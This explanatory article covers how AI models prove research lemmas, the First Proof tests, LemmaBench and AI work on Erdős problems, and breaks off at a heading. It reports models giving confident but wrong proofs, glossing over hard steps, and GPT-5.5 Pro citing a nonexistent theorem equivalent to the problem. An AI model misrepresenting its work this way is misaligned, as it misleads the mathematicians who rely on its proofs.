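# What AI models can prove: research lemmas, known techniques and the effect of more computation

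## What it means for a model to prove a lemma

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that generate text in reply to a request. Since 2025 mathematicians have used them to prove statements that come up in research, including lemmas, the smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. A model may produce a correct new proof, a correct proof that somebody published decades ago, or a wrong proof that reads just like a correct one. Anyone who wants to use the output has to check whether the proof is correct and whether it is new.

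### Statements, proofs and lemmas

A mathematical statement is a sentence that is either true or false, for example "the square of every odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4". Trying 3, 5 and 7 (the squares 9, 25 and 49 all leave 1) makes this plausible, but it settles nothing about the other odd numbers. A proof covers all of them at once. Every odd number has the form $2k+1$ for some whole number $k$, and

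$$(2k+1)^2 = 4(k^2+k)+1,$$

which is a multiple of 4 plus 1.

The result becomes a lemma when it is used to prove something else. Suppose we want to show that two odd squares never add up to a square. By the lemma, each odd square leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, so their sum leaves remainder 2. No square leaves remainder 2, because odd squares leave 1 and an even square $(2m)^2 = 4m^2$ leaves 0. Mathematicians would call the statement about sums the theorem. A lemma differs from a theorem in its purpose, but it needs an equally complete proof, and some lemmas have stayed useful longer than the theorems they were first used to prove.

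A conjecture is a statement that people have reason to believe but nobody has proved. An example is the twin primes conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, still called it a conjecture in November 2026.

A research lemma is a statement that a mathematician doing research needs on the way to a larger result. It plays the same role as the toy lemma above but is much harder. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) drew most of their test questions from lemmas in their own unfinished work, each with a human proof of roughly five pages or less. One of the questions is whether every network contains a fairly large set of nodes that are only weakly connected to each other, where an inequality between matrices defines "weakly connected" precisely.

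### How a model writes a proof

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a likely continuation of the text before it. The Indian Express article *When machines do math* describes the output as statistically plausible, with no built-in guarantee of truth.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. On a hard lemma, it may try one approach, run into an obstacle, go back, test a special case and try something else. It then writes the proof that the user reads, usually in ordinary mathematical prose. The units of text in the working are called reasoning tokens. The computation that produces them is part of inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it.

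A setting called reasoning effort partly determines how much a model may write while working on a proof. In the First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), a test on unpublished research problems, the organisers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at "max" effort, while the entry from Anthropic used Claude Opus 5.5 at "high". Each developer defines its own labels, so the labels are not on a common scale. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) give what they call a very rough estimate that the proofs OpenAI published in October 2026, from a model it had not released, took on average 1 to 20 million tokens each. Even at 1 million tokens, a finished five-page proof would be well under one per cent of what the model wrote.

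Longer written reasoning makes a correct proof more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT a question from 1983 about whether an optimisation method developed by Yurii Nesterov always converges. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the model kept returning incorrect proofs, but the steps before the error were often sound. Ryu put the sound parts into the next prompt and tried again. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. Ryu was acting as the verifier, which here means the person, second model or program that accepts or rejects a proposed proof.

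A harness is software that takes over Ryu's part. It calls a model repeatedly to write a draft, list the draft's errors and repair them, and it follows a rule for when to stop. The base model is the language model without that software. A harness can mix several base models; one called ProofCouncil, written by an academic team, uses five from three companies. First Proof (2026) reported that in October ProofCouncil solved nine of ten research problems for $1,888, whereas a single query per problem to GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Both runs were one-shot, meaning that each system ran once on a problem with no further human input, though ProofCouncil made many model calls within its run. The harness may not be the reason for the two extra problems, because the two runs also differed in their models and their use of tools (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *From Solvers to Research*, 2026).

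### Proofs that a computer can check

Prose proofs need competent readers, who are scarce. The alternative is to write the proof in Lean, a formal language and program in which a computer checks every step. The toy lemma begins in Lean as `theorem odd_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 % 4 = 1`, which declares a whole number `n`, the assumption that it is odd, and the conclusion. The definition of "odd" comes from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. The proof follows, often as a series of commands called tactics, each of which runs a small search or calculation. Nobody has to trust the tactics, or the model that chose them, because everything they produce passes through the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean that accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of the logic. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*,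 Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) say they have language models write Lean because the models are unreliable. Their simplest system alternates between the model writing and Lean checking.

The kernel checks the proof only against the statement at the top of the file. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, in Hindustan Times, explains that a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Another limit has been how few problems could be formalized. In May 2026 Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi (2026), for *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that only a handful of problems could go into Lean and the rest needed natural language. That has changed quickly. Leech and colleagues counted 372 results in OpenAI's October collection and found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, though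 nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Finding, proving and settling

The sentence "the model proved it" can cover three different events.

The model may have found a proof in the literature. Models are trained on a great deal of mathematics and many can search the web, so a question that looks open to the person asking may already be answered in an old paper that uses different terminology. Finding that answer is useful, and often faster than asking colleagues, but it is evidence of the model's ability to search. Jiang and colleagues describe a screening of 700 conjectures labelled "Open" in a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The researchers classed 13 as addressed. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature, and only five seemed to have been newly solved by the model.

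The model may instead have proved an unpublished lemma, whose authors have a proof but have not made it public. The model cannot have read that proof, which removes the most direct form of contamination, where a solution is in the material a model trained on or can look up. But somebody else may have proved the same thing earlier. To guard against this, Abouzaid and colleagues excluded any question for which a trial run with a model turned up an earlier answer they had not known about. Success on an unpublished lemma is good evidence that the model can construct a proof, although somebody had already established that the lemma has an answer and that a proof of a few pages exists.

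The third possibility is that the model has settled an open problem, a question for which no complete solution was known. The statement may be false, or its shortest proof may run to hundreds of pages. Specialists have tried for decades to solve some open problems, while others are open because hardly anyone has tried them. An unpublished lemma that held up an expert for a month may therefore well be harder than an obscure question that has been on a list for fifty years. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that current models are very good at searching long lists of problems for the easy ones, and that many failures go unreported alongside the successes.

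The label can also change later. An apparent solution to an open problem becomes a rediscovery if someone finds the result in an earlier paper. The proof is still correct, but it no longer shows that the model went beyond what people had already done.

### What the olympiads showed

The first results to attract wide attention came from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. Both were specialised provers, and experts first translated the problems into the systems' formal languages. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language throughout, and IMO coordinators gave it 35 points, a gold-medal score. Three former medallists graded an OpenAI model that year and gave it the same score. The Indian Express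 reports perfect scores for several models in 2026, none certified by the coordinators.

These results showed that a model could write an argument of many steps that survived expert marking, but not that it could do research. Where a question comes from seems to matter more than whether its answer is known. Quanta Magazine drew the line between puzzles with known answers and open questions, which cannot be quite right, since an unpublished lemma has a known answer too. A contest committee picks problems that a gifted teenager can solve in one sitting with elementary tools, and it polishes the wording. A research lemma takes whatever form a larger argument needs, and it may depend on a specialised literature that few people know. Abouzaid and colleagues called contest mathematics "an artificial domain" for this reason. In their preliminary trials, some months after the gold-medal scores, the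 best public models struggled with many of the ten research questions when given one attempt at each.

The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported that some mathematicians found AI companies' test problems contrived. Many benchmarks written for AI also ask for a number or a formula so that a program can grade the answers. FrontierMath, a well-known set of expert-level problems, works this way. A model can pass such a problem with the right answer and a faulty argument, which would not be enough to prove a lemma.

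### The parts of research that the tests leave out

Even a model that proved every lemma it was given would cover only one stage of mathematical research. Somebody first has to decide that a question is worth asking and find definitions that make sense of it. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about such shapes and Richard Hamilton had invented a process for deforming them. Abouzaid and colleagues say that their own test, which consists of well-formed statements, does not assess how well a model chooses questions, frames definitions or builds theories.

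Much ordinary research lies in between. A mathematician who knows a theorem under strong assumptions may spend months working out which of them are necessary, and only then know what statement to prove. Sometimes mathematicians find the statement by accident. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and their collaborators used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to look for large values of a certain quantity attached to permutations. When they studied the program it produced, they recognised an unexpected structure of high-dimensional cubes.

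The tests also don't measure understanding. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. The argument is written in Lean, and Hindustan Times reports that he admits he does not yet fully understand it. If the code and its opening statement are correct, mathematicians will know that the hypothesis is true before any of them can explain why.

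### The steps of the task

For someone who has a lemma and wants a model to prove it, the work runs in this order.

1. Choose the statement. This is harder than it sounds: Abouzaid and colleagues report that it takes significant effort to pick out of a larger project the lemma that carries the weight. They kept only questions that fitted on one page and that the models could restate in their own terms before starting.
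2. Judge whether known methods may reach it. Castelvecchi found in May 2026 that models were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature, with a few surprising exceptions. The favourable case is therefore adaptation, in which changing, combining or transferring existing methods is enough. A lemma that seems to need a new theory is a poor first candidate.
3. Run the model. A single query to a strong base model is cheap and shows how far the easy route goes. Keep the exact prompt, the model version and the effort setting, because without them nobody can say later what the result demonstrates.
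4. Decide the budget. If the first answer fails, the choice is between more attempts, a higher effort setting, a harness, and a person who guides the model as Ryu did. Fix in advance the sum at which to stop.
5. Check the proof. A second model is a useful first filter, but Castelvecchi notes that models miss many errors and report some that do not exist. Acceptance has to rest on an expert who has read every step, or on Lean together with a person who has read the formal statement.
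6. Establish what is new. Search for earlier proofs of the same statement and for the source of each main idea, and credit them. This crediting is called attribution, and it comes last because only a correct proof is worth the search.

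## Testing models on lemmas whose proofs are unpublished

If a lemma has been proved but the proof is unpublished, a model's failure to prove it counts against the model, whereas a failure on an open problem could also mean that the statement is false. The model has no published proof of the lemma to copy, so a success counts in its favour. The mathematicians who proved the lemma also remember how long it took them, which gives some idea of its difficulty, and graders can compare the model's answer with a correct proof.

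A lemma can be used in only one test, because once the organisers release its proof, later models may be trained on it. First Proof has therefore collected ten new problems for each of its three tests in 2026. Suitable problems are scarce, and Abouzaid and colleagues, who started the project, estimate that a typical mathematician comes up with a few a year. The organisers also changed the rules each time, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which rules applied.

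### February: ten lemmas and no referees

The eleven organisers drew the first batch of questions from their own research. Over a few weeks they tried about 20 questions on GPT-5.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and they kept ten, at most one from each organiser. Abouzaid and colleagues tried the extra questions to find the limits of what the models could do, and they did not require the models to fail on a question in order to keep it. They kept the human proofs to about five pages because of the public models' technical limits, and they concede that many of the questions were too small to publish on their own.

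In early February the organisers posted the questions with encrypted answers, and on 13 February they released the answers. In the week between, anyone could try any system, with any amount of help. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but did not require them. They gave no grades and left mathematicians to discuss the answers on a message board.

The public models GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but experts found only two of them correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) discuss the best of the public models' answers alongside their own proofs, so that specialists can judge for themselves.

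The companies' own efforts went much better. OpenAI mostly used a model it was still training. OpenAI thought five of the proofs were probably correct, or six counting Problem 2. Mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Google's Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, solved six problems in the majority opinion of the experts who read its proofs, though they disagreed about Problem 8.

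Some of the difference between the public models' two proofs and OpenAI's five or six may come from repeated attempts and from people choosing among them. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* described the companies' internal efforts as far ahead of their public models, but the organisers gave the public models one attempt, without human help. OpenAI's attempt took a week, and The Sociable reports that mathematicians with expertise in the relevant fields worked alongside the models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

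First Proof's rules required the model to produce every mathematical idea itself, without human help even in isolating the core of a problem. Nobody could check whether participants complied, because they ran their own systems, and a finished proof doesn't show how many drafts came before it or whether a person told the model which approach looked promising. Even if a company had published complete logs, outsiders could not have confirmed them by rerunning an unreleased model. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers also found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check for correctness.

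### June: the organisers run the tests

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure. The organisers ran every system themselves and admitted only public models and harnesses that call public models. This excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* notes, so the June scores don't measure what unreleased systems could do.

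This time outside mathematicians supplied the problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They promised not to work for AI companies from March to September, and not to discuss their problem with any AI system except through a service that keeps no data. Before the test, an expert referee checked each human proof, and the contributors wrote down what they thought was new in their argument and how hard it had been.

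In late April the organisers tried the problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped two problems because the models' answers showed that their results followed quickly from the literature. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten. The screening did not include GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available through a service that keeps no data.

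The organisers ran the test between 28 May and 1 June. They copied each system onto a new cloud server, gave it the ten problems and let it run unattended for up to 24 hours. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting and with one fixed prompt. University teams entered three harnesses. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and the Moonshot harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

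About 30 specialists graded the 39 answers, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each answer carried an animal name instead of the system's name. Two or three referees read each one and chose among four grades modelled on those of mathematical journals: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two count as passes.

The distinction between minor and major revisions matters most, and the organisers gave the referees a practical test for it. A revision is minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to repair the error without checking the repair. The organisers also told referees never to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, had understood the scheme to require correct citations. In practice, poor citations could keep an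 answer from getting the top grade but could not make it fail.

Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The editors graded the 39 answers using the referees' reports. They passed 17, five of them as essentially flawless, found that three needed major revisions, and rejected 19. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed. The table shows these results alongside what the contributors had written about the difficulty of their problems.

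| Problem | Difficulty, according to its contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | Several days to find the example | ProofCouncil, Moonshot, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 2, discrete geometry | Quick for someone who knows the contributor's earlier proof, perhaps years without it | ProofCouncil, Moonshot, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 3, discrete probability | Hard to judge; needs a connection between two areas | ProofCouncil |
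| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of one person's working time | None |
| 5, stochastic differential equations | Four to five weeks for a group of three | ProofCouncil |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months of serious effort by two people | Moonshot, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | All four |
| 8, matroids | Suitable for an advanced graduate student | None |
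| 9, algebraic combinatorics | Not long, once one knows a certain trick | ProofCouncil, Moonshot, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | None |

The difficulty of an unpublished lemma is known only from how long people spent on it, and that predicts these results poorly. Two mathematicians spent months on Problem 6, yet two systems proved it with essentially no flaws. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed Problem 8, gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction and a 40–50% chance of verifying it, but no system passed.

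A pass did not always mean a full answer either. Problem 3 starts with non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that add up to 1 and independent random variables $v_i$, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It asks for which $p$ the inequality

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i w_i v_i \ge p\Big] \ge p$$

always holds. The contributors themselves had only a partial solution, which covers all $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil missed that range, because it did not spot the connection to a known conjecture on which the contributors had relied. It did prove the inequality for $p = 1/k$ and, apparently for the first time, for $p = 2/k$ with $k \ge 6$, and it found counterexamples for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees judged this correct and new.

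#### A new route, a subtle error and a complete failure

The most impressive proof in the batch was for Problem 5, which concerns a heat equation on an interval, with random noise everywhere and an infinitely concentrated push wherever the temperature is zero. Such a system may eventually reach a statistical equilibrium, a probability distribution over temperature profiles that no longer changes with time, and the question is whether there can be more than one. The push is too irregular for the classical methods, so the contributors instead compared how solutions with different starting profiles behave in the long run.

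ProofCouncil took a different approach. It first used the stochastic sewing lemma to bound the accumulated effect of the push. This bound allowed it to treat the equation as a small perturbation of the heat equation with noise alone, which has a known Gaussian equilibrium. A standard change-of-measure argument then shows that after a finite time the full equation gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the Gaussian equilibrium. This intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the contributors' own, and uniqueness follows from it by a classical argument. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless but thought the exposition could be better.

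GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, also claimed a complete proof of Problem 5. It correctly proved that an equilibrium exists, which is the easy half. For uniqueness, it cited a theorem as if it applied to every starting profile, but the theorem is only guaranteed to apply outside a set to which the known equilibrium gives probability zero. A second equilibrium could lie entirely within that set, so the citation leaves out the case that the problem asks about. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

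Every answer failed on Problem 4, which came from Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The problem is roughly to prove that if a four-dimensional box, thin in one direction, can be mapped onto a second box without enlarging any two-dimensional area, then the first box must be large in one of two specified ways. ProofCouncil got furthest. Its answer went somewhat beyond the literature and made clear that the main result was still unproved, but it lacked Guth's most novel idea and ended with a complicated inequality that it gave no reason to believe. Moonshot proved a weaker theorem. GPT-5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent earlier theorem that was essentially the problem itself and deduced the result from it. Momus began with two inequalities that cannot be true, since doubling every dimension of both boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32.

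These failures fit a pattern the referees reported across the batch. The answers tended to work through routine steps in great detail but pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes appealing only to "standard arguments".

#### Six or seven, four or five

Counts of the passes for the two leading systems differ by one because of Problem 6. ProofCouncil passed six problems but returned nothing for Problem 6, because a series of errors from OpenAI's servers outlasted the harness's time limit. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed, since GPT-5.5 Pro did and ProofCouncil did at least as well on every other problem. Scientific American therefore gave the best score as "six or seven". In October, First Proof described ProofCouncil's nine correct answers as two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven.

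GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. The model passed four problems on its first run, or five counting the retry. ProofCouncil leads by two passes whether Problem 6 is left out (six against four) or credited to both systems (seven against five). Six is the safer number to quote for ProofCouncil, because counting a seventh pass means guessing about a proof that does not exist.

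### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

First Proof's organisers kept most of the June procedure for the third batch. They tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for up to 24 hours without human input, and thirty reviewers graded the anonymised answers. The limit on the human proofs rose to 12 pages. The reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In June, a correct proof with bad references and a proof with a small mathematical error could both receive "minor revisions".

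The organisers also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Correctness scores run from −1 to 1, and an answer counts as correct at 0.5 or above (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*).

A simplified version of the rule makes the incentive clear. Suppose that a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system that gives its own proof a probability $p$ of being correct can then expect

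$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

from submitting it, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. In June a system lost nothing by submitting a proof that was almost certainly wrong.

| System | Base models | Answers submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
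| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Only Siege declined any problems. It answered five and got three right, so 60% of its submitted proofs were correct, compared with 40% for MerLean, 70% for GPT-6 Astra and 90% for ProofCouncil. On the simplified scoring above, Siege would score +1 and MerLean −2, although MerLean solved more problems. It is harder to say whether Siege declined the right problems. Two of the answers it submitted were wrong, and public models of the time could solve all five problems it left blank, since each problem in the batch was solved by at least one system.

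When a system returns no proof, the mathematician using it loses only the price of the run, while a wrong or partly correct proof also wastes the reader's time. One referee in June thought that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10. Counting solved problems could therefore undervalue a system that gives up when it can't find a correct proof, provided it does not give up too often.

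Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All ten of its answers contained major errors. The reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model in December 2025. In the next batch, planned for the first half of January 2027, First Proof will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail. MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, even though it could use Astra.

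### Comparing scores from different batches

In February the public models got two problems right, in June GPT-5.5 Pro got four or five, and in October GPT-6 Astra got seven. The models probably did improve, especially since the permitted length of the human proofs rose from five pages to eight and then to 12. But these tests can't measure the size of the improvement, because the problems were different each time, what counted as a pass changed, and First Proof did not rerun GPT-5.5 Pro on the October set.

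Ten problems is also a very small sample. If they were drawn at random from a large supply of similar lemmas, seven correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 90%, and five with a rate from about 25% to 75%. Comparisons within a batch are more reliable because every system faces the same problems. In June, ProofCouncil did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on all nine problems they both answered, which is better evidence of how the two compare than their totals are.

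In June the contributors chose arguments that needed a nonstandard insight, and the final ten were problems that several strong models had failed to solve in half an hour. GPT-5.5 Pro would therefore probably do better on ordinary lemmas from the middle of a paper than its June score suggests. The screening also put Momus at a disadvantage relative to GPT-5.5 Pro, because Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had already failed on these problems, while GPT-5.5 Pro had not been tested on them. Momus passed one problem, but its team reported technical faults in at least four of its calls, so its score is weak evidence of how good the harness is.

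The page limits have the opposite effect. Someone with an unproved lemma doesn't know whether its shortest proof is eight pages long or eighty, and none of the three batches tests models on lemmas that need long proofs.

### LemmaBench and automatic grading

Having specialists referee the proofs is impractical for hundreds of lemmas. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) instead uses a pipeline that runs almost entirely on language models. Its lemmas come from newly posted preprints, so their proofs are public, and it guards against contamination by using preprints too recent for the models to have trained on.

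The pipeline first finds every lemma in a preprint's source file. Most of them make no sense alone. One example is "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even". A language model reads the paper up to that point and adds the missing definitions: $F$ is a function on the positive numbers with $F(x) = F(1/x)$, while $G(t) = F(e^t)$ and $H(t) = G(t) + 1$. Now the lemma is complete, and the proof takes one line,

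$$G(-t) = F(e^{-t}) = F(1/e^{t}) = F(e^{t}) = G(t),$$

from which the claim about $H$ follows at once. The pipeline then discards lemmas that still depend on the rest of the paper, and since February 2026 also those that carry a reference, because they are probably known already. A model gets one attempt at a proof in numbered steps, and another call to a language model decides whether the proof is valid.

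As the example suggests, many lemmas in real papers are easy, so LemmaBench tests everyday lemmas, while First Proof tests selected hard ones. In the latest round, the best model, GPT-5.5, still proved only 49 of 120 lemmas from the last week of April 2026 (40.8%). The best rates in the two earlier rounds were 12.3% for August 2025 and 29.6% for February 2026.

Peyronnet and colleagues interpret this as very fast progress, but GPT-5 was the best model in both earlier rounds, and its rate more than doubled between them. Either OpenAI had improved GPT-5 without renaming it, or the February lemmas were easier for it, perhaps because of the new filters. Lemmas from the same paper also tend to resemble each other, and the 120 in the latest round come from at most 31 preprints.

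The choice of judge makes an even larger difference. The 40.8% comes from GPT-5.5 grading its own proofs. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the same proofs and Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8%. Peyronnet and colleagues use GPT-5.5's figure because it was the strictest of the three judges, but that doesn't show that its grades are correct.

Mathematicians checked 44 proofs in the first round and none in the later two. They confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs that the automatic judge had accepted, depending on the model. If the 83% rate still held in April, the true figure for that month would be nearer 34%. The judge's figures may also be too low, because the check did not count correct proofs that the judge had rejected. In February, when GPT-5 had to approve each step of its proofs separately, its acceptance rate fell to 15%, partly because it rejected imprecisions that mathematicians would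 accept.

Some of the statements are also faulty. When mathematicians reviewed lemmas that GPT-5 had extracted and labelled self-contained, they agreed with that label for 90% of them. A lemma with a missing assumption may be false as stated, and then no model can prove it.

arXivMath, which *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists beside LemmaBench as a test drawn from recent papers, needs no judge, because like FrontierMath it asks only for final answers. Peyronnet and colleagues note that leading models reached about 60% on it when they were getting around 15% on LemmaBench, though the questions differ, so the comparison is loose.

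An automatic judge seems likely to miss an error like the one in GPT-5.5 Pro's proof for Problem 5, which cited a real theorem in slightly too strong a form. This risk applies to the results of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, who report that their new harness, Ansatz, passed all ten June problems, with nine proofs that a model verifier accepted in full and a partial answer to Problem 3. The nine include a proof for Problem 4, on which every system had failed in June. The results include continued searches, so they are not comparable with a single 24-hour run. First Proof also published the human solutions on 10 June, after which a system with web access could in principle find them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues say that acceptance by their verifier differs from validation by experts. Guth or another specialist in metric geometry would have to read the proof for Problem 4 before anyone could count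 the problem as solved.

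## Testing models on open problems

A model that solves an open problem cannot have copied a complete solution, because none was known, and the result is new to mathematicians. But a failure is weaker evidence against the model than a failure on an unpublished lemma, because the open problem may be too hard for anyone to solve at present. Graders must also judge an unfamiliar argument without a known solution to compare it to, unless the organisers design the test so that a computer can check the answers.

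### What announcements leave out

Most of the evidence about open problems consists of announcements by companies or enthusiasts that a model has solved something. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, points out that little of this evidence comes from controlled experiments. He objects that people announce successes but not failures, that they often don't disclose what a success cost, that they don't say how much a human helped, and that part of the solution may already have been in the literature.

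The unreported failures matter most, because the success rate can't be calculated without them. Five announced solutions might come from ten attempts or from ten thousand. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in October 2026, when it published results from an unreleased model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed to have solved 372, or roughly 9%. It did not reveal which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't calculate the success rate for famous problems or for any one field.

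Cost matters because any mathematician can afford to spend $50 on finding a solution, but not $500,000. OpenAI's solutions took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of reasoning with its public models. That average may be misleading because it appears to leave out the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model failed.

People can help a model slightly by how they word a prompt, or far more by suggesting a promising technique. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, an amateur, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. In its October prompt, OpenAI told the model that it was meant to solve the problem even if it was "open". The blogger thezvi quotes part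 of that prompt in *New Math from OpenAI*.

Contamination ranges from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe this range and warn that it can be hard to say where a given solution falls. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester. They add a fifth objection to Tao's four, that announcements don't compare models. If a model solves a problem in May, nobody knows whether a competitor's model, or last year's, would have solved it too.

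### The Erdős record

Paul Erdős's problems have been the main source of such announcements. Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, and in 2023 Bloom began collecting them on erdosproblems.com. In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Most of these problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas of mathematics.

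Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before AI models had contributed much, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved", some because somebody had noticed an old proof. AI's first contributions, in October 2025, were also old proofs, which GPT-5 had found in the literature.

On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that he and Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously and that no human had solved before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof of that one, and Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic.

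Tao started a public catalogue of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which helps to separate these cases. In early 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* cited the catalogue and reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October. Most of that help was literature search. In many other cases, the article reported, models had combined existing theorems into a new or improved solution, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original, valid proof with little human input.

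The results became more substantial in the spring. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) recounts that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Problem 1196. The problem is to determine how large, in a certain sense, a set of numbers can be if none of them divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Price says that he does not know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, but Barreto helped him find people who did. In May, a paper on the problem appeared with Tao as a co-author.

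All of these solutions came from models that anyone could use. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates had produced most of the new results up to then, even though the companies had stronger models of their own. Then, on 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Problem 90 on Bloom's list. On 1 August it announced that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, had produced ten more results, three of them on Erdős problems.

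It is hard to say how many problems AI has solved. An online tracker, *Erdős problems in the AI era*, shows the resolved share of the database rising from 35.5% in its first snapshot to 47.2% by September 2026, but it does not attribute solutions to models or to people. The count may also omit some AI proofs. Tao writes that the site holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct, and that a substantial number are still waiting for an expert to volunteer to vouch for them.

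#### Why the whole list is a poor benchmark

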